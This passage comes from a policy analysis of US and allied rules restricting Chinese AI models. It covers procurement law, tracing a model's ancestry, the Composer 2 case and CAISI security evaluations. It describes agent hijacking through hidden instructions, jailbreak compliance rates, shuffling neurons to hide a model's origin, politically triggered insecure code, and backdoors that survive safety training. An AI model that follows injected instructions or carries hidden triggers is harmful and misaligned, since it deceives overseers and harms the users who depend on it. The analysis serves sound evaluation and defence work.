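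Summaries of the law differ on which AI is "covered". WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) includes AI systems domiciled in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or subject to foreign influence or control. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* also describes a ban covering all four countries. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* stresses that the provisions mainly target DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer. The statute also has a paragraph headed "Consideration of guidance", separate from the removal requirement, so part of the section may be less strict than the summaries suggest.

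Contractors may not use covered AI either. Freshfields compare this rule with Section 889, the Huawei ban, but describe it as narrower, applying only to a company's work on a defence or intelligence contract. On that description, a consulting firm with a Pentagon contract could use a DeepSeek model for a Spanish client, but could lose the contract under Section 889 for having a Huawei router in its Madrid office.

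The Secretary can grant waivers case by case for purposes that include scientific research and, according to the legislative site Legis1, national security functions. A waiver therefore depends on how the Pentagon wants to use the model, and good test results alone are not enough. Section 6604 of the same act requires the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from all their systems.

The table sets out what each ban appears to cover.

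| Ban | App | Developer's hosted service | Weights run locally | Derivative models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon (Section 1532) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear if an American company made the derivative |
| US intelligence agencies (Section 6604) | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Texas, New York, Virginia | Yes | Partly, through limits on devices or networks | Not clearly | Not clearly |
| Australia | Yes | Yes | Possibly, as a "product" | Unclear |
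| Taiwan | Yes | Yes | Not clearly | Not clearly |
| South Korean ministries | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Even under the Pentagon's ban, the broadest of these, it is unclear whether models derived from banned ones are covered. Suppose a company in Ohio trains Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen further and sells the result to the Army. The company can argue that its product is American if the test is where the system is domiciled and who controls it. But the ban could still apply if the test is who developed the AI, since Alibaba may have done most of the development in Hangzhou.

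### Bills that would go further

The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would extend a ban to every federal agency. It would require the Federal Acquisition Security Council, the body behind the Acronis order, to keep a public list of AI from foreign adversaries. Agencies would need approval from Congress and OMB before buying or using anything on the list, according to MeriTalk. MarketBeat's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* mentions limited exceptions for research and counterterrorism. A company could get off the list by proving that no adversary controlled or influenced it, which is evidence about ownership rather than what the model does.

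The bill has not become law, and other measures were also unfinished in the autumn of 2026. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that drafts of the defense act for fiscal year 2027 include provisions on AI procurement and on adversaries' AI. In mid-October, the House and Senate still had separate versions of the act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A milder bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*).

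The executive branch has not banned Chinese models for everyone either. As of October 2026, it had not added Chinese developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List in response to complaints that they copied American models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The list restricts what Americans may export to a company. Zhipu, a large Chinese developer, was already on it, but that has not stopped anyone from downloading Zhipu's weights.

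### The GSA clause, from a ban to an exception

GSA rewrote the origin provisions of its AI contract clause twice in 2026. The March draft told contractors to "use only American AI Systems". It defined these only as "AI systems developed and produced in the United States", which does not settle whether a model that an American company trained on foreign data qualifies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) incorrectly says that the draft did not define the term. The draft also banned any AI component that a non-US entity had made or controlled. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, the draft applied both to AI that a contractor delivered and to AI that the contractor used while doing the work.

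Taken literally, the ban would have left the government with almost no AI models to buy. Kramarczyk and Robbins point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* that it extended to foreign open-source data and research. American developers train on text and code from all over the world and build on methods from foreign universities, so the ban would have covered their models too.

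The June draft replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of language models that US-incorporated entities developed, managed and operated. Holland & Knight (2026) list two of its tests for foreign control: no foreign government may be able to compel disclosure of government data, and no entity under an adversary government's direction, influence or control may develop or operate the core model. Incidental foreign components, such as open-source software and published research, became acceptable if they did not introduce security risks or foreign control. The draft therefore favored American models over French ones but still allowed both, and it excluded Chinese core models.

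This draft drew objections over flow-down, the duty to pass terms on to suppliers. It included terms for the "LLM Developer", meaning whoever designed, trained or made available the underlying model. A contractor that downloads free weights has no contract with the developer that could include those terms. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, called the obligations unworkable for open-weight developers. Another trade group, ACT, asked GSA in its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) to exempt open-weight developers that host no service. Nvidia, which sells the chips that many buyers run open models on, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

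GSA accepted part of this. Will reports that the October text applies only when the government is buying AI, so a contractor's internal tools are normally exempt. Contractors now have to pass the terms down only to subcontractors that handle government data. They also don't have to pass down the foreign-control terms for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data. This exception doesn't cover models whose developers publish only the weights.

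These provisions are hard to reconcile. Suppose a contractor builds the benefits agency's summariser on an open-weight model downloaded for free. The developer never sees the appeal files, so it does not handle government data, and the contractor seems to have no terms to pass down to it. But GSA's exception for fully open models would be unnecessary unless the foreign-control terms could otherwise apply to the developer of a downloaded model. A cautious contractor will therefore want a signed commitment from the developer, which has little reason to sign one if it gives its weights away. This affects American open-weight developers as well as Chinese ones.

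### Whether full openness deserves easier terms

Published training data and code let buyers check a model in ways that weights alone do not. An outsider can search the data for planted material, such as documents meant to make a model write insecure code when it sees a certain phrase. In principle, the outsider can also repeat the training to see whether it produces a similar model. British inspectors similarly wanted a way to connect the Huawei code they had read with the deployed product.

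In practice the check is much weaker for a model. Retraining a large model can cost millions of dollars, and small differences in hardware and in the order of calculations mean that a second run rarely produces identical weights. Nobody can read trillions of words of training data, and a search can easily miss something. As Will describes it, the exception requires the developer to have published the materials but doesn't require anyone to have examined them.

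The distinction also does little about foreign control, which the terms are supposed to address. Once a contractor has copied a model to its own computers, the developer cannot read the agency's files or change the model from abroad, whether or not it published the training data. A Chinese government order to the developer would have no effect on that copy. The remaining danger is that the developer trained something harmful into the model beforehand, and full openness helps a little with that. GSA's distinction makes some sense as a rule about inspection, but it would make more sense if the exception required an inspection.

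### Tracing a model's ancestry

An origin rule that covers derivatives requires buyers to know which earlier models a product came from. The simplest way to find out is to ask the supplier for a declaration. This is inexpensive, and a supplier that lies to the federal government risks heavy penalties. But an honest supplier may not know which models its product came from. A reseller relies on what a software company says, and that company may have bought a tuned model from a third firm that never mentioned the base model. GSA's October clause calls for "best efforts" from contractors in vetting their AI subcontractors, which allows for some missed cases.

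A component inventory, or AI bill of materials, is more systematic. It lists the base model, its version, the datasets and the software, ideally with a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the hash of a supplier's weights matches the published hash of Qwen, the two files are almost certainly identical. But changing a single parameter changes the hash completely, so hashes can't be used to show that a modified model was derived from Qwen. For derived models, the buyer must again rely on the supplier's word, unless someone records and signs each stage of training as it happens.

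Investigators who have both sets of weights can compare them directly. Suppose two models each have a table of 10 million numbers at the same point in the network. Write the tables as long lists *a* and *b*, and calculate their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top line is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom line is the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. Identical lists score 1. Two unrelated lists of n random numbers centred on zero typically score within about 1/√n of 0, or roughly 0.0003 for 10 million entries. Developers start training from random numbers, so independently trained models tend to score close to 0. Further training usually changes the weights so little that a derivative's score against its original stays close to 1. A score of 0.98 across many such tables would be very hard to explain by chance.

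Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the simple version of this test. The order of the artificial neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so an engineer can shuffle them and rearrange their connections to match without changing the model's answers. The entries then no longer line up, and the measured similarity drops sharply. An investigator can try to undo the shuffle by matching neurons first, though heavy retraining or a change of architecture makes this harder. A more common obstacle is that investigators can't get the weights, because companies that sell hosted services keep them secret. GSA's June draft expressly said that contractors did not have to disclose theirs.

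A buyer can still compare outputs by giving two models the same few thousand prompts, measuring how often they produce the same words, and comparing the result with the rate for models known to be unrelated. This requires only ordinary access to the product. However, two models can also produce similar outputs because they were trained on the same websites, or because one was trained on the other's answers. The latter, called distillation, copies behaviour without copying weights.

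Distillation could cause a test of a model's outputs to identify the wrong country of origin. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six leading Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If they are right, some Chinese models may answer much as American ones do, and an output test might identify them as American. A comparison of weights would show that their weights were not derived from an American model's.

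None of these methods is ready to support a strict legal ban on its own. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), lists tools for tracing the origin of harmful models as something researchers still need to develop.

### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor is a popular tool for writing software with AI. In March 2026 its American maker, Anysphere, released Composer 2, a model built on Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anysphere presented Composer 2 as its own model. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the House committees that later investigated the case noted that the public learned about Kimi only after an independent developer identified it as the base model.

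The developer had found an internal model name that included "kimi" in data the product sent back. He had not compared any weights. Anysphere then confirmed the model's origin and later described it in a technical report. If its engineers had chosen a neutral label, the origin might have stayed secret much longer.

Most of the rules above would have missed Composer 2 as long as nobody knew it was built on Moonshot's model. An app ban that lists DeepSeek's app doesn't cover Cursor. A contracting officer who checked where the supplier was incorporated would have found an American company. OMB's optional question about whether any training took place outside the United States could have revealed the foreign training, but only if the agency had asked it and Anysphere had counted Moonshot's training as part of Composer 2's. A bill of materials would have worked if it had to name the base model.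 A buyer could not have compared Composer 2's weights with those of Moonshot's model, because Anysphere did not release Composer 2's weights.

Even with the facts known, it is unclear whether Composer 2 counts as American or Chinese. Lee Robinson, an Anysphere executive, said that only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model went into Moonshot's base model, and the rest into Anysphere's own training. Composer 2 is mostly American by that measure, but Anysphere's training started from Moonshot's weights and could have left a hidden behaviour in place. A rule for derivatives needs a threshold, and the share of computing is a poor one because it doesn't measure how much of the original model survived.

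The case shows that customers who cared about a model's origin, for whatever reason, could not have relied on the product's name to identify it. The case is little evidence that Composer 2 was dangerous, because customers could use it without sending code to Moonshot.

### The House report and the disclosure plan

The Composer 2 disclosure helped make derivatives a political issue. In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) began a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, with Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash as case studies. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees examined the models' origin, data and training, and whether American open-weight models were good enough to compete.

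The committees published their findings on 20 November. Bot Mutiny found no accusation in them that the three companies had broken the law. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since a hobbyist who tries a model once counts the same as a bank that runs it all day. The committees are more persuasive on why companies choose these models, which they say are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. In the latest independent ranking that the committees consulted, the top American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

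In their foreword, the chairmen compare these models with Huawei equipment and warn of another expensive removal. The House Homeland Security Committee concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A model is much harder to find than a radio on a tower because companies can adapt it, rename it and pass it on without disclosing its origin. But replacing a model should also be far cheaper. DoorDash told the committees that it could take up to six months to replace one deeply embedded model, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately.

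The chairmen have a stronger argument about future dependence. They point out that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Neither step would disable weights a company already has, but a company that had built its products around one family of models could find the next version expensive or unavailable.

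The report makes 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they include:

- an American initiative to build open-weight models
- a standard for establishing where a model comes from
- an AI bill of materials
- a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models.

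The bar would also cover the government's own systems, with a narrow waiver process. It would be much broader than the current law, and stricter than GSA's October clause, which normally doesn't cover a contractor's internal tools. It would be hard to enforce before the standard and the bill of materials existed, so the order in which Congress adopted these ideas would matter a lot. The bar would depend on a model's origin, even though the evaluations would produce evidence of how the models behave.

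Purchasing rules cannot stop attackers from using a model, as one of the report's own examples shows. The chairmen cite break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attack did not require the victims to buy anything from DeepSeek, and a ban on buying its models would not have stopped an attacker from downloading one.

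Two days before the report came out, Reuters described a less restrictive idea from the Trump administration. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making US companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage use of these models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

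Disclosure would give buyers information they now struggle to get. A rule that covered derivatives would have revealed Composer 2's base model at launch. Disclosure would not help when suppliers don't know their own model's ancestry. A label alone could also mislead, because it would be the same for a company that sends customer data to a server in China and one that runs Chinese weights in Virginia. Airbnb made this point in its reply, saying it ran its few Chinese models only through approved US-based providers. China's embassy in Washington objected to "politicizing" trade and technology.

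### Treating local weights and foreign services differently

Industry had made its case before the House report appeared. On 24 July, 32 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, asked US policymakers to support open-weight models and avoid premature restrictions. *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes their admission that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are difficult to trace. They argued that open weights also let users control their own data, examine a model and avoid depending on one supplier. Miller's *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* (2026) covered the same appeal for Fox Business. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also urged lawmakers to preserve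 access to open-weight models, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

Many of these companies make money from open models, by selling chips and cloud services or by building products on free weights. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the comments to GSA from Nvidia and ACT suggest a workable version of it, which is that a purchasing rule should treat a service under foreign control differently from weights that the buyer runs itself.

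After the sale, a foreign government can do more to a hosted model than to one the buyer runs on an isolated computer. It can order the operator of a hosted service to copy a user's files, change the model for one customer or switch it off. No test before purchase can rule this out, just as reading Kaspersky's code could not reveal what the next update would do, so an origin rule is a reasonable response for hosted services. Weights on an isolated computer do not change until the buyer replaces the file, so a test result stays valid for longer. The buyer can also block the model's connection to the outside.

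The committees reply that running a model locally does not remove what its developer put into it. According to the foreword, a company that adopts a model also brings in its developers' priorities and assumptions. One of the report's five findings is that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This objection is serious when the model can act, for example by writing code that a power company will run or by using tools connected to the internet. It is weaker when the model sorts old documents on an isolated machine under a clerk's supervision. Running a model locally reduces the risk of foreign control enough that justifying a blanket ban requires further evidence, but buyers still need to test the model.

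A ban on Chinese weights can also leave governments outside the United States and China more vulnerable to US export rules. In June 2026, a US export directive led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends open-weight models as one protection against this, since no foreign government can withdraw a copy that the user already holds. It adds that this option is both more capable and more politically exposed than people assume. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an ally that adopted the US origin rules in full would lose much of this protection.

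## What a model's origin reveals about its safety

Governments cite several risks when they restrict Chinese models, and a buyer can deal with some much more easily than others. The table lists six of these risks and shows whether the buyer can remove each one by running the weights on its own computers, and whether testing can find it.

| Risk | Does running the weights locally remove it? | Can testing find it? |
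|---|---|---|
| Data sent abroad | Yes, if the buyer blocks outside connections | Partly. A buyer can monitor what leaves its network, but not what a foreign provider does with it |
| Legal pressure on the developer | Yes for orders that come after the download, no for earlier ones | No |
| Political bias | No | Yes, in the languages and on the subjects that testers try |
| Weak safeguards | No, and it can make them weaker | Yes, for known kinds of attack |
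| Insecure code | No | Largely, if someone checks the code |
| Hidden behaviour set off by particular inputs | No | Only if testers come across the trigger or find signs of it inside the model |

Many buyers cannot run a strong model locally. Gomes points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that data centres in most countries lack the specialised chips for advanced models. Institutions there typically choose between running a limited model on ordinary servers and sending their data to an outside provider. If that provider is foreign, the data goes abroad whether the company is Chinese or American.

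Running a model locally can weaken its safeguards. A hosted service often has filters that block dangerous requests or answers, but these do not come with the model's weights, so a buyer who downloads the model has to add its own filters.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

Much of the public evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

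Some of the widest gaps were in security. CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task. At the benefits agency, a claimant could hide a line in an uploaded document that tells the model to describe the claim as strong. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

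CAISI also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that, on politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers echoing the Chinese Communist Party as the American models did.

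CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines instead of using DeepSeek's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. So an agency that downloaded the same weights would get the same weaknesses.

The Commerce Secretary said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", a broad conclusion to draw from tests of one foreign company. Outsiders also disputed some of the scores. *Latest open artifacts (#15)* (Lambert and Brand, 2025) said that CAISI's result for V3.1 on a well-known programming benchmark was far from the accepted figure, though several other scores were close to DeepSeek's own. CAISI has since acknowledged that its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it sets up the model differently. The disputed scores measure how capable DeepSeek's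 models are, so the dispute does not affect the hijacking or jailbreak results.

CAISI's next two evaluations did not report hijacking or jailbreak tests. In December 2025 it reported that answers from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese but only 7% in English. A tester who asked only in English would have missed most of the bias.

CAISI (2026) estimated in May that the capabilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro were about eight months behind those of the best American models. The gap was about two months by DeepSeek's own figures. V4 Pro scored 74% on public programming problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The private test may be harder, but a developer can also train on public problems, deliberately or not, and so report scores that overstate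 what its model can do. CAISI committed to its tests before it knew the results, so it could not have picked only those on which DeepSeek did badly.

CAISI tested security again in July 2026, this time on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes simulated office work in which testers hid attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model and situation, they used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of these hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran an automated system that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task, delivered in one way.

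GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even under a jailbreak, but never refused during any of 10 tasks that involved building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI scored how fully the model answered those questions but did not check whether the answers were correct.

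Later that month CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability, so the tests did not compare safeguards.

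In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the next model in its series, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee writes that NIST has identified the company's newest model as the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. For an agency choosing a summariser, that ability is not a defect in the product, because it mostly matters to people whom others might attack with the model, and they face that danger whether or not the agency buys it.

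### Whether country explains the results

GLM-5.2 is evidence against the idea that Chinese origin by itself makes a model easy to hijack. Its developer works under the same government as DeepSeek and also publishes its model's weights, but no public attack hijacked GLM-5.2.

Age could be part of the explanation, since GLM-5.2 came out about a year after R1-0528 and developers had learned more about defending agents by then. But age does not explain the original gap well, because Anthropic released Opus 4 within a week of R1-0528, and DeepSeek's V3.1 was newer than R1-0528 but less secure. Age better explains differences in capability. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking when it was tested, performed about as well as closed models four to seven months older.

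Openness is harder to rule out because of how CAISI set up its tests. In the 2026 security tests, the closed American models had the outer filters that ordinary customers get, while the Chinese open-weight models had no added filters, as they would if a buyer downloaded them and did nothing more. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between the products as they come, but it cannot show how much of the difference is due to the developer's country, because the models also differed in openness and filters.

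A better test of whether a model's country of origin affects its safety would compare American and Chinese open-weight models under the same conditions. The 2025 evaluation included one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but NIST's summary gives a single jailbreak compliance rate of 8% for the American models. If that is a simple average of all four, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. That would still be far below DeepSeek's 94%, so openness alone would not explain DeepSeek's result.

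Open-weight models from other countries are also easy to manipulate. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a study by Cisco's security researchers, tested eight open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. It found "profound susceptibility" to attack, especially to attacks spread over several messages, which worked two to ten times as often as single-message attacks. Cisco ran the tests on its own commercial platform and has an interest in selling protection, but it did find the same weakness in models from different countries.

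Closed models have a related weakness if the developer lets customers train them further. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with as few as ten examples and less than $0.20 of computing. The same method worked on Meta's open Llama 2. Both models are old, but the experiment matters to purchasing because agencies and resellers often customise the models they buy, and test results for the original model may not apply to the customised one.

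The developer's own choices seem the most plausible explanation for the security evidence, but this is a judgement, because CAISI has tested only a handful of developers and none of its comparisons isolates one cause. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests to GLM-5.3 and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Critics replied that such protections are harder to enforce after people download the model. Still, a developer can improve its safeguards from one release to the next, and a rule based on country doesn't take those improvements into account.

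A model's country of origin does explain political bias. Chinese rules require every provider of generative AI services in the country to "adhere to core socialist values", while American developers have no such requirement. How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. A ministry that uses it to brief diplomats on Taiwan should worry far more than an office that uses it to sort invoices.

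### CrowdStrike's experiment with politically sensitive prompts

Political training might also affect work unrelated to politics. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike looked for this effect in code written by DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in 10 areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They then varied the standing instructions that the model receives before each task. In one version, they told the model that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. Others mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. The researchers ran each task five times under each of the 121 versions, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model scored the security of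 every answer from 1 to 5. The researchers used the raw weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have caused the results.

Without the added words, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The rate rose to 27.2% when R1 was told that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". R1 also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it. Some of the refusals came after R1 had written a detailed plan for the code.

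In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site worked, but anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. Each time the researchers repeated the request, the resulting site had severe flaws. The sites R1 built for a football fan club also had flaws, though much milder ones.

The experiment is large overall, but some of its figures rest on small samples. If the 27.2% comes from a single version of the instructions, it represents 68 flawed answers out of 250, and chance could easily move it by five or six points in either direction. With 121 versions, a few would also stand out by chance. CrowdStrike calls several of the differences statistically significant but does not say whether it adjusted for the number of comparisons. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the overall pattern, since the worst results cluster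 around subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive.

The scoring is a smaller concern. A human reviewer checked 85 of the answers, and the scoring model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Its mistakes should not create a difference between prompts unless the sensitive words also affected its scoring. A more serious problem is that CrowdStrike published the ordinary error rates of two Western models but no figures on how the sensitive words changed their code, so readers cannot tell how unusual R1 is. R1 was also ten months old when CrowdStrike published its results.

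CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests "emergent misalignment" as a possible cause but did not test this. Lawfare explains that in emergent misalignment, training for the "correct" answers in one narrow area leads to bad output in others. A model trained to treat Falun Gong as something bad may then do worse work whenever the name appears.

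The effect also appeared, often more strongly, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Comparing weights would trace this model to Llama, which is American, even though the behaviour came from R1, which is Chinese. Buyers who applied an origin rule only to the base model would miss the Chinese source.

Ordinary tests would probably miss the effect too, because few of them mention Tibet. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it. An aid group that works with Uyghurs could find the problem quickly this way because its everyday prompts would include the sensitive words, while a dental clinic might never type any of them.

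### Planted behaviour that survives testing

Someone who wanted to plant a flaw in a model would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to guess. To study such flaws, researchers have trained models to behave normally until a certain phrase or date appears in the prompt, and then to write vulnerable code or ignore their instructions. These models can do well on standard tests because the tests do not contain the trigger. In some experiments, the planted behaviour survived further safety training. When researchers trained a model to stop misbehaving on prompts they had found to set off the behaviour, it sometimes learned to respond only to the exact trigger, which made the flaw harder to find.

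Guessing is a poor way to find a trigger. If the trigger is three words in a fixed order, drawn from 10,000 common ones, there are one trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million would have covered one in a million. Researchers have had some success by looking instead at a model's internal activity, which can change when the model is about to misbehave. This requires access to the weights, which a buyer has with a Chinese open-weight model but usually not with an American hosted one.

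These experiments show that planting such behaviour is possible, but not how often developers do it. The researchers who looked for signs of a planted flaw usually had the advantage of knowing there was one.

If testing cannot rule out a hidden trigger, the buyer has to rely on the people who trained the model. Supporters of origin rules can reasonably infer that it matters whether a hostile government can give those people orders. The House committees' warning about the limits of ordinary evaluations supports this view.

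The same research also gives buyers a reason to examine domestic models just as closely. A developer's government could plant a flaw, but so could an employee or a hacker who gets into the training system. Outsiders may not need to break in, because developers collect much of their training text from the public internet. In experiments, researchers have planted simple triggers by adding a few hundred documents to a model's training data. American and Chinese developers that collect the same web pages can collect the same planted documents.

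A developer's country is useful evidence about whether a hostile government could direct the developer's work. It is much weaker evidence about whether employees, hackers or web pages planted in the training data could introduce a flaw. A purchasing rule that requires testing only for foreign models therefore leaves domestic models unchecked for flaws introduced in these other ways.

### An illustrative calculation

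How much a buyer should rely on a model's origin depends partly on how good the buyer's tests are. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10% of the models in group A and 2% of those in group B have hidden flaws. The buyer tests models before using them, and every model without a flaw passes.

If 100 of 1,000 models from group A have a flaw, a test that finds 80% of flaws rejects 80 models. The other 20 flawed models pass along with the 900 sound ones, so a model that passed has a 20/920, or 2.2%, chance of having a flaw. If the test finds only 20% of flaws, 80 flawed models pass, and the chance is 80/980, or 8.2%.

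For the general formula, let *p* be the share of models in the group that have a flaw, and *d* the share of flaws that the test finds. The flawed models that pass make up *p*(1 − *d*) of the group, and the sound models make up 1 − *p*. The chance of a flaw in a model that passed is the first amount divided by the sum of the two:

P(flaw | pass) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)] = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

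| | No test | Passed a test that finds 20% | Passed a test that finds 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 8.2% | 2.2% |
| Group B | 2% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

A group A model that passes the better test is almost as safe as an untested group B model, and would be equally safe if the test found about 82% of flaws. Banning group A and accepting group B without testing therefore protects the buyer about as well as testing group A well. But the ban also excludes all 900 sound models in group A, which the test would pass, and some of them may be cheaper or better at the job.

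With the weaker test, a buyer learns much more from a model's origin than from a pass. An untested group B model has a 2% chance of a flaw, about a quarter of the chance for a group A model that passed. An origin rule makes the most sense when tests are this weak, as they probably are for hidden triggers. Tests for known jailbreaks are closer to the stronger test because testers can simply try the jailbreaks. The same buyer could then reasonably rely on tests to guard against jailbreaks and on origin to guard against sabotage, particularly if the model will write code for a power grid.

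Origin still helps predict flaws after a good test. If both groups take the test that finds 80% of flaws, a group A model that passes is about five times as likely to have a flaw as a group B model that passes. But testing shrinks the difference in risk from 8 percentage points to less than 2, and whether the remaining difference justifies a ban depends on how much damage a flaw could do. Testing also cuts group B's risk from 2% to 0.4%, and a buyer that exempts domestic models from testing loses that benefit.

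The calculation assumes that the test is equally good at finding flaws in both groups, which favours testing. Someone who plants a flaw can study the published tests and design around them, so a test that finds 80% of accidental flaws might find far fewer deliberate ones. The calculation also groups models by country. If flaws vary more between developers than between countries, as CAISI's results suggest for hijacking, a buyer would learn more by grouping models by developer.

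A buyer can estimate how well its test works by having one team plant flaws in copies of a model and another team look for them. If the second team finds 12 out of 20, the test catches roughly 60% of flaws of that kind. The rates for groups A and B are much harder to estimate, because a count of known flaws leaves out any that the tests missed.

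## The safety documents suppliers must provide

Most buyers begin with what the supplier has written about its own product, and many look at nothing else. Few plant flaws in a model to see whether their tests find them. Federal agencies, cities and companies ask for much the same documents, including a report on red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

| Document | What it could show about safety | Who checks it |
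|---|---|---|
| Model card | The developer's account of training, known risks, precautions and test scores | Usually only the buyer's staff, by reading it |
| Acceptable use policy | Which uses the developer forbids or advises against, but nothing about how the model behaves | The buyer's lawyers, for conflicts with the planned use |
| Test results | How often the model fails, if the supplier describes the questions and the scoring | The buyer, if it can get the questions and repeat the test |
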